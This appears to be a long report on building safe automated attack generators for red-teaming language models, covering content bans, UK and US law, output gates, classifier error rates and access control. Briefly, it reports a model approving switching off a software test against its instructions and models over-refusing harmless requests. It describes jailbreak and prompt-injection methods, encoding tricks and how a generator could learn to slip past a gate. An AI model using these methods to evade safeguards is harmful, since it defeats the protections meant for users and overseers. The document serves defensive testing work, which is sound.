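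The opposing argument is that a fixed rule ignores too much context. Suppose a user mentions early in a conversation that the "test assistant" belongs to a former partner. The resulting email might contain nothing a filter forbids, but a generator that has read the whole conversation could recognise the abuse. Campbell and colleagues argue on similar grounds that safety measures should analyse intent rather than rely on fixed rules or keywords.

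Models do take some account of context. In the teamwork study, Claude Opus gave approval three times to switch off a faulty software test, although its instructions forbade changing the tests. But it always refused when switching off a check could hurt someone, including in a task where the check protected people with a sesame allergy. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined requests for help with experiments on AI systems, some of them involving distress. Claude's refusal rate rose from 15–17% to 51% when the user said that one such experiment was not for research, and Kimi's rose from 13–18% to 55%.

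That sensitivity to purpose is valuable with honest users, but a dishonest user would leave the sentence out or claim to be a researcher. The generator's judgement is therefore most useful for catching cases that the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee, and least useful for deciding when to make an exception to a rule. A tool can let the generator refuse requests that the rules allow, but never approve requests that they forbid. If each refusal goes to a person who can check the authorisation, a mistaken refusal delays the test but doesn't leave an unexplained gap in it.

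## What should an attack generator never produce?

An attack has to try to get forbidden content out of the target, but it seldom has to contain that content. To find out whether a chatbot would explain how to make a nerve agent, a tester needs a disguised question, perhaps set inside a story or backed by a false credential. The generator can write that question without information about how the agent is made, and any dangerous text would come from the chatbot's answer.

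A tool can pursue dangerous attack goals and still obey strict limits on what it writes. Testers would lose very little if the tool were banned from writing usable instructions for making nerve agents, but banning the whole topic would leave the chatbot untested where a failure matters most.

### The goal, the attack, the answer and the record

Every test involves four texts, and where the danger lies depends on the kind of test:

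| Text | Jailbreak: will a chatbot explain a nerve agent? | Injection: will an email assistant leak a secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack goal | Names the danger but explains nothing | Names the leak but gives no way to cause it |
| Attack | Usually harmless to read | May work on a stranger's assistant |
| Target's answer | Dangerous if correct and detailed | Dangerous only if the mailbox holds real secrets |
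| Stored record | Gathers the dangerous answers in one file | Gathers working attacks in one file |

In the jailbreak test, most of the danger comes from the target's answer, which the generator doesn't write. The tester can reduce this danger by cutting the answer off after a few lines, which is often enough to show whether the target is refusing. In the injection test, the attack itself is dangerous, because anyone who stole it could replace the tester's address with another.

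Some attacks contain what they are meant to elicit, such as the translation requests that Wallace and colleagues filtered out of GPT-Red's training. Harmful content can also enter the generator's messages later in a conversation. For example, if the target gives part of a recipe, the generator may quote it back while asking for the rest. A ban on harmful content therefore has to apply to every message the generator writes, not just the first.

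Records of attacks need as much care as the attacks themselves. Microsoft's local red-teaming tool stores each attack with the target's reply, and in Microsoft's sample record both are in Base64, so someone skimming the file or searching it for dangerous words would not see what it contains. A record may also include the judge's scoring guide, which would have to contain a correct weapon recipe if the judge checked recipes for accuracy. It is safer to have the judge assess whether the target tried to help.

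Testers need detailed records to repeat a test and check the verdict. One compromise is to keep the attack and the verdict but delete the harmful part of the answer once a person has confirmed the verdict. This doesn't work for material that is illegal to make or possess even briefly.

### Sexual material involving children

In tests for sexual content about children, the attack's goal can be stated neutrally, but a detailed attack may itself be a sexual description of a child. The generator would then produce abusive material before the target had answered. The ban on such descriptions should also cover fiction and role-play, because fictional framing is a common jailbreak strategy.

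Sexual abuse images made by a model can still harm real children. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes offenders who create abuse images of children they know or of existing victims, and who use AI imagery to groom and blackmail children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such images, discovered a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) adds that the material may make it easier to start offending, and warns against claims that it could reduce harm by serving as a substitute.

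Safe tests exist for parts of the problem. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, an industry guide, includes tests of whether a system describes or facilitates abuse, or fails to block it, as well as whether it generates images. To check how well a chatbot keeps track of a user's age, a tester could claim to be 12 and ask about alcohol or betting many messages later. This test needs no sexual content, but a chatbot that passes it might still misapply its rules on sexual content.

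One indirect test for image models comes from Thorn, a nonprofit that develops child-protection technology. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) explains Thorn's reasoning that a model that can produce images of both children and nude adults can probably combine the two. A tester can check for each ability separately without making an illegal image.

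The test shows a risk but can't measure how well the model's safeguards would resist an attack. Removing one of the abilities is also hard. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary work in which researchers automatically filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept, such as images of children. The model could still produce an image of a child wearing glasses. A developer therefore can't assume that filtering the training data has made the dangerous combination impossible.

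### UK law on authorised testing

AI-generated child abuse images are already illegal to make, possess or distribute in the UK. The Home Office wrote in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that companies were legally blocked from testing whether a model could produce such images, or faced significant legal risk if they tried. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that testers could be prosecuted for illegal images created during a test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

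Since 29 June 2026, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has allowed the Secretary of State to create a legal defence for authorised testers, covering activities carried out "in the course of, or in connection with" testing whether a technology can create prohibited material. That wording seems broad enough to include writing the attacks.

But the section doesn't protect testers until the Secretary of State has made regulations, which Parliament must approve, and then authorised the testers. The government doesn't appear to have made those regulations yet, so testers can't rely on the new defence.

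The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation and make breaking those conditions a criminal offence punishable by a fine. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), authorised testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. The government also promised an expert group to design safeguards against leaks, protect sensitive data and support the researchers' wellbeing. An authorised tester would therefore still be responsible for the answers, the records and the people who review them.

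The defence could apply to text as well as images. Section 112 lists the offences for which the regulations may provide a defence, including publishing obscene material, sending indecent messages over a public network and possessing advice on how to abuse children sexually. The list also includes requesting the creation of a fake intimate image of an adult. If the image would show a real person who had not consented, a tester might commit that offence by sending the attack, even if the target system refused.

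Section 72 of the Act, which was not yet in force in August, could also affect the generator itself. The section makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or possess a "thing" for creating child abuse images or facilitating their creation, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A "thing" includes a program and electronic information, so a set of attacks written to make an image model produce abuse images could arguably count.

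The UK government says the offence targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. The Act provides a defence for work done to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but the defendant has to prove it. A company that sells an attack tool to the public would be unwise to rely on either.

### The position in the United States

According to Mithani, as of September 2025 the United States had no federal protection for companies or researchers who test whether a model can create child sexual abuse material. Laws in Arkansas and some other states allow for adversarial testing, but they do not protect testers from stricter federal laws.

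Federal law can apply even if the image shows no real child. Section 1466A of the federal criminal code covers computer-generated images that meet the legal standard for obscenity, according to *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*, an explanation by the law firm Traverse Legal. Congress added the obscenity requirement after the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban in 2002. The requirement offers testers little protection, because they can't know before an attack runs whether the resulting image will meet the standard.

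Legal uncertainty already limits testing. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that Thorn would do more red teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky. When one of its models doesn't perform as expected, the organisation's engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are authorised to store and review abuse material.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, recommends a narrow federal safe harbour, a legal protection for people who meet set conditions. She also suggests the Department of Justice could issue a public letter promising not to prosecute such testing. A letter would be quicker, but a later administration could withdraw it. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks for state laws that provide a safe harbour for good-faith prevention work and clarify liability for attempts. State laws alone would not remove the risk of federal prosecution.

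A safe harbour could also attract offenders who pose as safety workers, so Pfefferkorn proposes limiting immunity to a particular company's employees and contractors. *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a Pixel Envy blog post, supports changing the law but doubts that xAI is much interested in making its Grok model safer. Legal protection would remove an obstacle for companies that want to test, but it wouldn't make other companies test.

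### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Correct and detailed instructions for such a weapon would be as useful to a thief as to the tester, and nobody could take them back after a leak. The ban should therefore cover quantities, the conditions a procedure requires, corrections to a failed attempt and anything else that would bring a reader closer to a weapon. It should not cover merely naming a substance, which an attack may need to do.

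Intent and purpose matter more under laws on weapons and terrorism than under laws on abuse images. US federal law prohibits distributing information on making a weapon of mass destruction if the person intends it to be used for a violent crime or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 prohibits collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist, but allows a defence of reasonable excuse. A genuine tester therefore probably has a stronger legal case under these laws, but a leak would be just as physically dangerous whatever the tester intended.

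One stand-in is a made-up procedure for an imaginary compound. The tester puts it in the target's instructions, labels it secret, and has the generator try to extract it. This shows whether a false credential or a fictional frame can get the target to break a rule, but not whether the target would reveal real chemistry it learned in training.

To test that, someone has to ask about real chemistry. The tester can cut the reply short and record only whether the target began to comply. But a target may begin helpfully and then write something vague or wrong, as the many false successes in Moshood and colleagues' experiment suggest. A short reply can show that the target failed to refuse, but an expert would have to read the full answer in a secure place to judge whether it was dangerous.

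### Malware

Malware can appear in the attack or in the target's response. In an injection test, the attack may contain a malicious program that the tester wants a coding agent to run, while in a jailbreak test, the tester asks the target to write one.

A generator almost never needs real malware for the injection test, because the weakness being tested is the agent's willingness to run a stranger's code. The code can write a harmless file or delete a dummy folder inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that the tester can restore afterwards. GPT-Red's attack goals included deleting directories, running untrusted code and sending a secret access key to a web address, all in training environments. The harmless action should still look risky, because if an agent reads a program, sees that it only prints a greeting and runs it, the tester learns little about what the agent would do with a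 destructive one.

The jailbreak test is harder to make safe, because a successful answer may be a working malicious program, and running it to check would add to the danger. The tester can instead ask for a program that breaks one of the application's own rules, such as one that changes settings on a test machine without asking. This tests whether the target can be made to break a rule, but it may still refuse to write ransomware if its developers trained it much more thoroughly against that.

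Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make or supply a program intending that someone use it for unauthorised access or damage. Professional security testers legally write working exploits, so banning all exploits would be too strict for some tools. A tool for testing language models has less reason to write exploits, and should at least never write code that spreads by itself or destroys data outside the sandbox.

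### Private data of real people

An attack that contains someone's real address or medical history exposes that person even if the target refuses. The data also goes to every company whose model processes the attack. Data-protection law in the UK and the EU requires a legal basis for using personal data, and testing doesn't automatically provide one.

Invented people are usually good enough for testing. An email assistant that leaks a fictional patient's prescription would probably leak a real patient's too, provided the fictional record looks real and is stored in the same place. The tester should use a copy of the application that contains only invented records, because a successful attack written about an invented patient may still return a real patient's details if the target has access to the live database.

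Invented people can't be used to test whether a model memorised real people's data in training, because their details weren't in the training data. A developer can get around this by adding invented records before training, but an outside tester can't. Testers can also try to extract their own details, or those of people who have agreed to take part. The ban on private data can therefore have an exception for consent, as long as someone checks the consent independently of the generator.

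### Systems the tester may not test

The main limit on an attack generator has to be a list of approved targets, because the same hostile email may be a proper test of the tester's own assistant but a crime if sent to someone else's. Content rules can also catch some misuse, for instance by rejecting attacks that include a real company's name or an outside address.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers, even when it is well intentioned. In the United States, the Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not bring charges for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, a policy Mithani cites as a model for child-safety testing. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports a clarification that techniques for researching an AI system's trustworthiness do not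 violate the US ban on getting around copyright protections. Neither the policy nor the clarification gives a tester the owner's permission.

The natural stand-in for a live application is a copy on the tester's own machines, like the simulated vending machine on which GPT-Red practised. A copy works less well if the owner's filters, data or settings are secret. The tester then has to ask the owner for access, because a more realistic attack doesn't replace permission.

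### What the model providers allow

Providers can forbid tests that the law permits. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains that usage policies generally prohibit inputs that elicit many kinds of undesirable output, including some that is legal. Breaking the usage policy also breaks the terms of service. An attack can violate such a policy even if the target refuses it, because the user has already sent the forbidden input.

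A tester may need permission from several companies. A shop can authorise attacks on its own chatbot, but it can't waive the rules of the company whose model runs the chatbot. If a third company provides the generator, its policy also applies to the request for the attack. Promptfoo warns that providers may disable accounts, so the risk is practical as well as legal.

The paper's description is from 2024, and policies change often, so a tester should read the current ones before each campaign. Anthropic and OpenAI do make exceptions through their verified-access programmes, but only for cybersecurity.

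Mithani found that few companies discuss their child safety testing publicly, possibly because they fear legal consequences. Meta, Microsoft and CivitAI committed in 2024 to Thorn's principles, which include red teaming for AI-generated abuse material. Anthropic said its own experts test for child sexual exploitation, but it didn't explain how in its published account. Outsiders therefore can't tell how these companies deal with the legal limits, or how much they leave untested.

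### Why a harmless stand-in can give the wrong answer

A harmless stand-in works best when the weakness being tested doesn't depend on the subject of the request. If an email assistant can't tell its user's instructions from a stranger's, a meaningless marker will reveal the problem as well as a real password would. Defenses against jailbreaks, however, are often specific to a subject. A model may have had months of training against weapon requests and none that covers an imaginary compound, so a test that uses the compound may not show how well the model resists weapon requests.

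The target's service may also use a separate filter for dangerous subjects, as GPT-5's service may have done in Hu and colleagues' tests. If an attack gets past a model's own refusals 30% of the time on any subject, and a filter stops 98% of the chemical-weapon requests that get through, the attack's real success rate on those requests is 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.6%. A test with the imaginary compound would never trigger the filter, so the measured rate would be 30%, which is 50 times the real rate.

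The error can also make a target look too safe. A tester who writes "never reveal this procedure" in the target's instructions gives the imaginary compound an explicit rule. The developer may have overlooked an obscure but real danger, leaving it with no such rule and no filter. Even if the target protects the imaginary secret perfectly, the tester learns nothing about that gap.

Testers can reduce the uncertainty by trying the same strategies on several subjects, starting with a harmless secret and moving on to mildly restricted advice. If a fictional frame works on all of these, it is worth testing cautiously on the dangerous subject, with short replies and a secure record. If its success rate drops sharply as the subjects become more sensitive, testers can't use the rate for the harmless secret to estimate the others. They should report the rate for each subject separately.

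### Absolute bans or case-by-case permission?

The argument for exceptions is that attackers don't observe the limits placed on testers. Pfefferkorn describes people who test models for abuse material as working "with one hand tied behind their backs". If a developer never tests the most serious failures directly, offenders may be the first to find them. Another objection to a fixed ban is that it applies equally to a government laboratory with a secure room and an anonymous paying customer.

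Case-by-case permission will sometimes go to the wrong person. Suppose a tool receives 10,000 requests for exceptions, 1 in 200 comes from someone lying about the purpose, and reviewers catch 90% of the liars. Five of the 50 dishonest requests would still succeed. The harm is limited if the tool then writes an email that makes a test assistant reveal a marker, but even one mistake may be too many if it writes instructions for a biological weapon.

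Honest testers would also gain little from that risk. Their attacks can ask for the instructions without containing them, so most of their tests would still work if the generator were absolutely banned from writing them. This is the best argument for absolute bans on sexual material involving children and on usable weapon instructions. It is weaker for private data, because the person concerned can consent, and it doesn't apply to attacks on outside systems, whose legitimacy depends on permission. Malware falls in between, since some professionals need working exploits but can get them from a tool built for that purpose.

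Where society wants a direct test of forbidden material, the UK's approach seems better than an exception inside an ordinary attack tool. A public authority would decide who may test and under what conditions. An authorised laboratory could then use a separate system with its own staff, storage and rules, so a customer of the ordinary tool could not unlock the same abilities by claiming to work there.

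This leaves gaps in what ordinary tools can test. The local version of Microsoft's tool supports seven risk categories, none of them specifically for child abuse material or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Leaving these subjects out is reasonable for a tool that many organisations can use. But even if a target resists every attack in the seven categories, the report should list these subjects as untested.

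## How are hard refusal rules enforced outside the generator?

A developer can write bans into the generator's prompt, but the generator may misinterpret them, justify an exception or follow a later instruction instead. An output gate is more reliable. This separate software checks each text the generator writes and blocks any that breaks a rule. The developer can then use a generator that rarely refuses, because the gate enforces the limits.

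### What "outside" means

A refusal rule is enforced outside the generator only if nothing the generator reads or writes can change the rule. A ban in the prompt fails this test because other text in the prompt can override it. Asking the model to check its own work also fails, since an explanation that led it to write something may also lead it to approve the result.

Generators that run programs need stricter separation. GPT-Red writes and runs code, and a similar generator could edit the gate's rules if it could reach the file that holds them. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) examined AI agents that carry out security tests and found that they mostly enforced limits by having the coordinating software check the details of each tool call. It recommends enforcing the limits in the operating system and in an external proxy, a relay that all network traffic must pass through. It also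 recommends letting only the user change the policy. For an attack generator, that rule is too loose because the user is the tester, and the limits have to bind the tester too.

An external gate also keeps the limits the same when the tester switches generators. Models differ widely in what they will write. In *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B refused about 95% of requests in three categories of attack. Llama 3.1 70B complied with 95% of requests in one of those categories but refused 97% of requests for attacks that steal secrets.

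*NOMOS* (2026) shows how the same rules can work for different models. It turns written policies into fixed checks on an agent's tool calls. Without the checks, 66.3% of one model's changes to data and 86.9% of another's broke the policy. The checks reduced both rates to a similar level. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) adds that auditors can inspect a gate at the boundary separately from the model.

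### Checkpoints from request to export

The first checkpoint reviews the requested goal before the generator writes anything, so it is the only one that can prevent a forbidden text from being written rather than just stop it from going further. The safest request form has the tester pick a goal, such as "send the planted marker BLUE-HERON-42 to the test address", from an approved list. If testers can write their own goals, someone has to review each new one before the generator receives it.

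Labeling attacks by type of harm is not enough to enforce a refusal rule. Users of Microsoft's local red-teaming tool can supply their own attacks, marking each as violence, sexual content, hate or self-harm. The tool uses the label to evaluate the reply, but the label doesn't limit what the attack contains.

The gate next checks that each seed contains no banned content and matches the approved goal. The developer can simplify this check by having the generator write a placeholder wherever the marker or the outside address belongs. Separate software fills in the approved values, and the gate blocks any seed in which the generator wrote an address itself.

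Each mutant needs to go through all the same checks again. The gate should compare it with the approved goal, not its parent, because a series of small changes could each pass a comparison with the parent and still end at a different goal. If an attack spans several messages, the gate has to check the conversation so far as well as the newest message. If the campaign uses encodings such as Base64, fixed software should apply them after the gate has checked the plain text.

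At the fourth checkpoint, immediately before the attack is sent, the gate compares the target with a list of approved systems. Microsoft's cloud tool accepts only models and agents that belong to the user's project or that the user has connected to it. The local version can attack any application the user connects through a short program, so an organisation that wants a list of approved targets has to add one itself.

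The target's connections need limits too. If a mutant contains a stranger's address in a form the gate fails to detect, the email assistant might send a message to it. A proxy that lets the assistant's mail reach only the test address would block that message.

The last checkpoint covers what the tool stores and exports. Microsoft's cloud tool removes harmful inputs from the results so that developers and non-technical staff don't have to read them. When the tool tests an agent hosted on Microsoft's platform for agent-specific risks, it also uses a temporary run that doesn't save the conversation. Exports need a separate check because an attack that is acceptable inside a sealed test environment may be dangerous elsewhere.

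### What each kind of rule can guarantee

| Method | What it can guarantee | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with an approved list | Only listed values pass | Mistakes in the list, and anything outside the field it checks |
| Search for fixed words or formats | Every text with that exact pattern is caught | The same content in other words |
| Trained classifier | Nothing about any single text | Some forbidden texts, especially unfamiliar kinds |
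| Model that reads a written policy | Nothing about any single text | Some forbidden texts, and it may misread the policy |
| Human review | Someone is responsible for the decision | Mistakes from fatigue or lack of expertise, and most texts in a large campaign |

A trained classifier can be wrong even if it always gives the same answer for the same text. Only exact matching of structured fields can strictly enforce a limit. Structured fields are separate entries with a defined format, such as a target's identifier or a recipient's address, so a program can check whether each entry is on a list. Searching free text for an address can't catch every case, because someone can write the address in words or describe its owner instead.

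*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) uses such rules to decide which tools an agent may call. Its gate compares the tool's name with an exact list and checks a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The paper describes a passing result as "full coverage, not a deny probability". The claim applies to the rule itself and assumes the software works correctly. If someone adds the wrong address to the list, the gate will approve it every time.

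A signature could also protect a campaign's approval. A supervisor would sign a record containing the goal, the target and an expiry date, and the gate would reject the campaign if anyone changed the record afterwards. The tester and the generator could read the approval but not create one.

None of these exact rules can determine whether a paragraph contains usable weapon instructions. That takes a classifier or a person, and both make mistakes.

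### The arithmetic of errors

Suppose a campaign produces 100,000 mutants, of which 100 contain forbidden content. The gate's classifier has 95% recall, so it blocks 95 of the forbidden mutants. It also has a 1% false-alarm rate, so it blocks 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones.

| Mutants | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
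| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

The classifier lets five forbidden texts through, and about 91% of the texts it blocks are harmless. It can still look very accurate, because harmless mutants outnumber forbidden ones by almost 1,000 to 1.

At two minutes per text, a person would need about 36 hours to review the blocked mutants and more than 3,300 hours to review all 100,000. A seed campaign of 936 attacks with the same share of forbidden texts would send the gate about one forbidden text on average, with roughly a 5% chance that the gate would let one through. A person could read all 936 in about 31 hours.

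The developer can make the classifier stricter. If that raised recall to 99% and the false-alarm rate to 10%, the classifier would let one forbidden mutant through and block 9,990 harmless ones. This is probably a good trade for weapon instructions, because nobody can take back a leaked procedure, and the search can replace the blocked harmless mutants.

However, the blocked mutants won't be a random sample, because a classifier for weapon instructions will wrongly block many attacks that merely ask about weapons. This leaves the same kind of gap in testing as a generator's refusals, and testers should report it in the same way.

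Another option is to use two classifiers and block a text if either one flags it. If each has the error rates in the table and their errors are independent, the gate would pass an average of 0.25 forbidden mutants and wrongly block about 1,988 harmless ones. Two classifiers with similar training will often miss the same texts, so the real improvement would be smaller.

### Evidence from Anthropic

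The best published evidence comes from classifiers that protect chatbots. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples based on a written list of what they should allow and block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, so 95% is a reasonable recall to use in an example.

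That version used about 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. *Constitutional Classifiers* estimated the computation by sampling 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chatbot and counting the text each classifier would have to process.

Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The older design checks the user's message and the model's answer separately. It can miss an answer that is harmful only when read with the question, so they replaced it with an exchange classifier, which checks the message and answer together as the model writes.

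That classifier required a lot of computation. In the next design, a smaller classifier checks every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the last design, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the protected model has already computed while writing. The probe adds almost no computation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier.

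| Design | Computation, compared with the older design | Serious failures found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the older design in this table also added about 23% to the compute needed to run the model, the last design would add less than 1%. This drop in compute is the clearest result. The evidence that the last design is also the hardest to beat is weaker, because it rests on a single failure in 198,000 attempts. At the older design's failure rate, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

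The number of serious failures also can't be used as the classifier's miss rate. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack only if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, so an attack that drew only one dangerous answer would not appear in the table. Nobody in the paid testing programme found an attack that worked on all eight questions against the design with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, using considerable effort and automated tools.

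The refusal rates are even harder to apply to an attack generator. Most of a chatbot's traffic has nothing to do with weapons, but an attack generator's gate constantly checks hostile text. Anthropic's classifiers also aim to block disguised questions about weapons, which an attack generator may legitimately write. The generator's gate has to allow those questions while blocking weapons instructions, so a developer who used a chatbot's classifier unchanged would probably lose many of the most important tests. The developer needs to train or adjust the classifier on the generator's own output and measure its errors on that output.

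The probe also depends on the internal numbers of one model, so a tester can't use it with a generator that runs on another company's servers, and would probably have to retrain it whenever the generator changed. But errors overlapped less between the probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers, and pairing the probe with a separate classifier gave the lowest attack success rate of the combinations tested.

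### Evidence from OpenAI

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take a written policy and a text, and reason about whether the text breaks the policy. A developer can change a rule by editing the policy, without collecting examples and retraining a classifier. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested the models on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right about every policy. The larger model was right 46.3% of the time, the smaller one 43.6%, and OpenAI's internal version, Safety Reasoner, 52.2%.

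The models' accuracy on each policy could be much higher than these figures. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, 92.6% accuracy on each would give 46.3% on all ten. On two older sets of moderation examples, the two gpt-oss-safeguard models had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, between 79% and 83%. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, which matters for bans that rarely change, such as those on weapon instructions.

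A model that reads a policy must also read the attack, and it may follow instructions in the attack. In one chat test of two such models, a user's message tried to make the model say "access granted" against its instructions. The larger model resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%. These figures come from chat, a use OpenAI doesn't recommend for either model, so they don't measure how well the models classify text. They are still a reason to accept only a fixed set of answers from such a model and to treat any other output as a block. Anthropic's output classifier produces a score instead of text, so an attack has less to manipulate.

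The reasoning also takes time and computation. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning accounted for as much as 16% of total computation in some recent launches. To reduce this load for subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers with high recall to find relevant content. Safety Reasoner then reviews only the content they flag, so it never checks text that they miss.

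In some cases OpenAI gives the user the answer while Safety Reasoner runs in the background, and steps in afterwards if necessary. An output gate has to finish its check first, because otherwise the target would receive the attack before the gate could block it. But an attack campaign can tolerate longer delays than a chatbot. At one second per check, 100,000 mutants would take about 28 hours to check one at a time, and much less if the gate checked many at once.

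Blocking whatever an ordinary model refuses is a poor substitute for using a classifier. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes asking models to screen biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxin cases but also 37.6% of the harmless ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost none of either.

### Keeping the gate out of the search

A mutation campaign can accidentally train the generator to get past the gate. Suppose the generator trains with GRPO and writes eight mutants. The gate blocks three, and of the other five, two succeed against the target and three fail. If the blocked mutants score 0, training makes texts like them less likely. However, a text can pass because it contains nothing forbidden or because the classifier failed to recognise forbidden content. The score doesn't distinguish between these cases, so training would also favour forbidden texts that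 the classifier misses.

The software should therefore remove blocked mutants from the group without scoring them, so that they have no effect on training. In this example, it would leave out the three blocked texts and calculate the advantages from the other five, giving each success 1.22 and each failure −0.82. In a search like GPTFuzzer's, the software shouldn't add a blocked mutant to the pool or tell the rewriting model which rule the mutant broke.

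GPTFuzzer's formula favours seeds with few tries, so if the tool doesn't count blocked mutants as tries, it may keep choosing a seed whose mutants never pass. To prevent this, the tester can set a limit, such as 20 blocked mutants per seed, after which the tool puts the seed aside for a person to examine.

A forbidden mutant that the gate misses joins the pool if it works on the target, and its descendants may share whatever the classifier failed to recognise. If each of the five missed mutants in the example had 50 forbidden descendants and the classifier caught half of them, another 125 forbidden texts would pass. A different classifier or a person should therefore check each successful mutant before the search builds on it. If someone later finds a forbidden text in the pool, the tool should delete its descendants too, which requires a record of every mutant's parents.

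GPT-Red's validity checks differ from a safety gate because Wallace and colleagues want the generator to learn from the zero reward for an invalid attack. Even their filter for attacks that already contain forbidden content is there to prevent easy rewards, although it looks like a safety rule. A tool can use both kinds of check if the safety gate sends only approved texts to the validity check.

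### When the gate stops working

A gate fails open if it lets texts through when it breaks down, and fails closed if it blocks them. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a filter that fails open. If the filter is down or takes too long, the request still completes without filtering. The response carries the normal success code, and only an error message in a separate field shows that the filter didn't run. A campaign program that checked only the code would treat the unfiltered text as approved.

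An attack generator has less reason to fail open than a product with customers waiting. If the filter were unavailable for 2% of a 100,000-mutant campaign, a gate that fails open would let 2,000 texts through unchecked, while one that fails closed would delay those tests until someone repaired the filter. The gate should also block any text that is too long to check, is in a language the classifier doesn't support, or gets an unreadable verdict.

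The gate should receive the complete text before releasing any of it. Microsoft's filter can send a long answer in segments and stop when it detects a problem, but by then the earlier segments have already gone out.

Testers can check the gate with a harmless string that the rules ban for this purpose. The tool submits the string before each campaign and at random times during it, and stops if the string passes. A blocked string shows that the gate is running and connected, though it doesn't measure how well the classifier recognises real weapon instructions.

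### Logs that don't store the hazard

If the gate saved every text it blocked, its log would become a collection of the most dangerous things the generator wrote. An auditor usually needs only the time, the campaign, the seed, the rule that applied, the classifier's score and the versions of the gate and generator. The log can also include a keyed fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text and a secret key. Auditors can use it to check whether the same text has appeared before, but nobody can reconstruct the text from it.

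Deleting blocked texts makes false alarms harder to correct, because reviewers can't check them afterward. For most rules, the tool can keep blocked texts in encrypted storage for a few days and give access only to trained reviewers. It should delete sexual material involving children and usable weapon instructions immediately, even though some of those deletions will be mistakes.

The gate's developers can still measure its accuracy on those subjects with a fixed test set, which a specialist organisation with legal authority may have to hold. That organisation could run the classifier on its own machines and return only the error rates.

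### Who may change a rule or grant an exception

Testers have a reason to relax a rule that keeps blocking their work, so someone else should control the rules. Microsoft lets customers configure content filters separately from the prompt and attach them to particular models, so an organisation can put someone other than the testers in charge of the filters. This separation is especially important for a classifier that reads a written policy, because anyone who can edit the policy needs only seconds to change what the classifier blocks.

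The gate should record each version of the rules, who approved it and why. Changing the rules, like changing the judge, starts a new campaign.

Many requests to the person in charge will concern false alarms. In the worked example, 999 harmless mutants were blocked, and a tester may need some of them to fill an empty cell. Releasing one corrects the classifier's error without changing the rule. But if reviewers wrongly released 2% of the 95 blocked texts that were forbidden, about two would pass in addition to the five the classifier had missed. Since only 1 in 12 blocked texts is forbidden, reviewers may also get into the habit of approving everything.

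An exception lifts a rule for a stated purpose. According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, most Azure customers can't fully switch off the default content filter and have to apply to Microsoft for modified filtering. An attack tool could have testers apply in a similar way for permission to test a new system or use the data of a person who has consented. A reviewer would confirm the permission with the system's owner or the person concerned, rather than rely on the tester's account. Each exception would cover one goal and one target and expire on a set date.

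Hard refusal rules have no process for approving exceptions. If a tester asks the tool to write usable weapon instructions, the reviewer should have no setting that allows it.

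## Who should have the generator and the attacks it finds?

An output gate restrains testers only if they can't bypass it. A company can ensure this by running the generator as a service, but not if it hands out complete copies. Deciding who gets the generator therefore also determines whether its refusal rules can be enforced.

| Arrangement | Who decides who may use it | On what evidence | Can they withdraw access? |
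|---|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps it internal | The developer | Its own tests and its own view of the danger | Yes |
| Verified testers get access | The provider's reviewers | Identity, past work, security measures and stated purpose | Yes |
| The developer publishes it | The developer once, then each user | None about the individual user | No |

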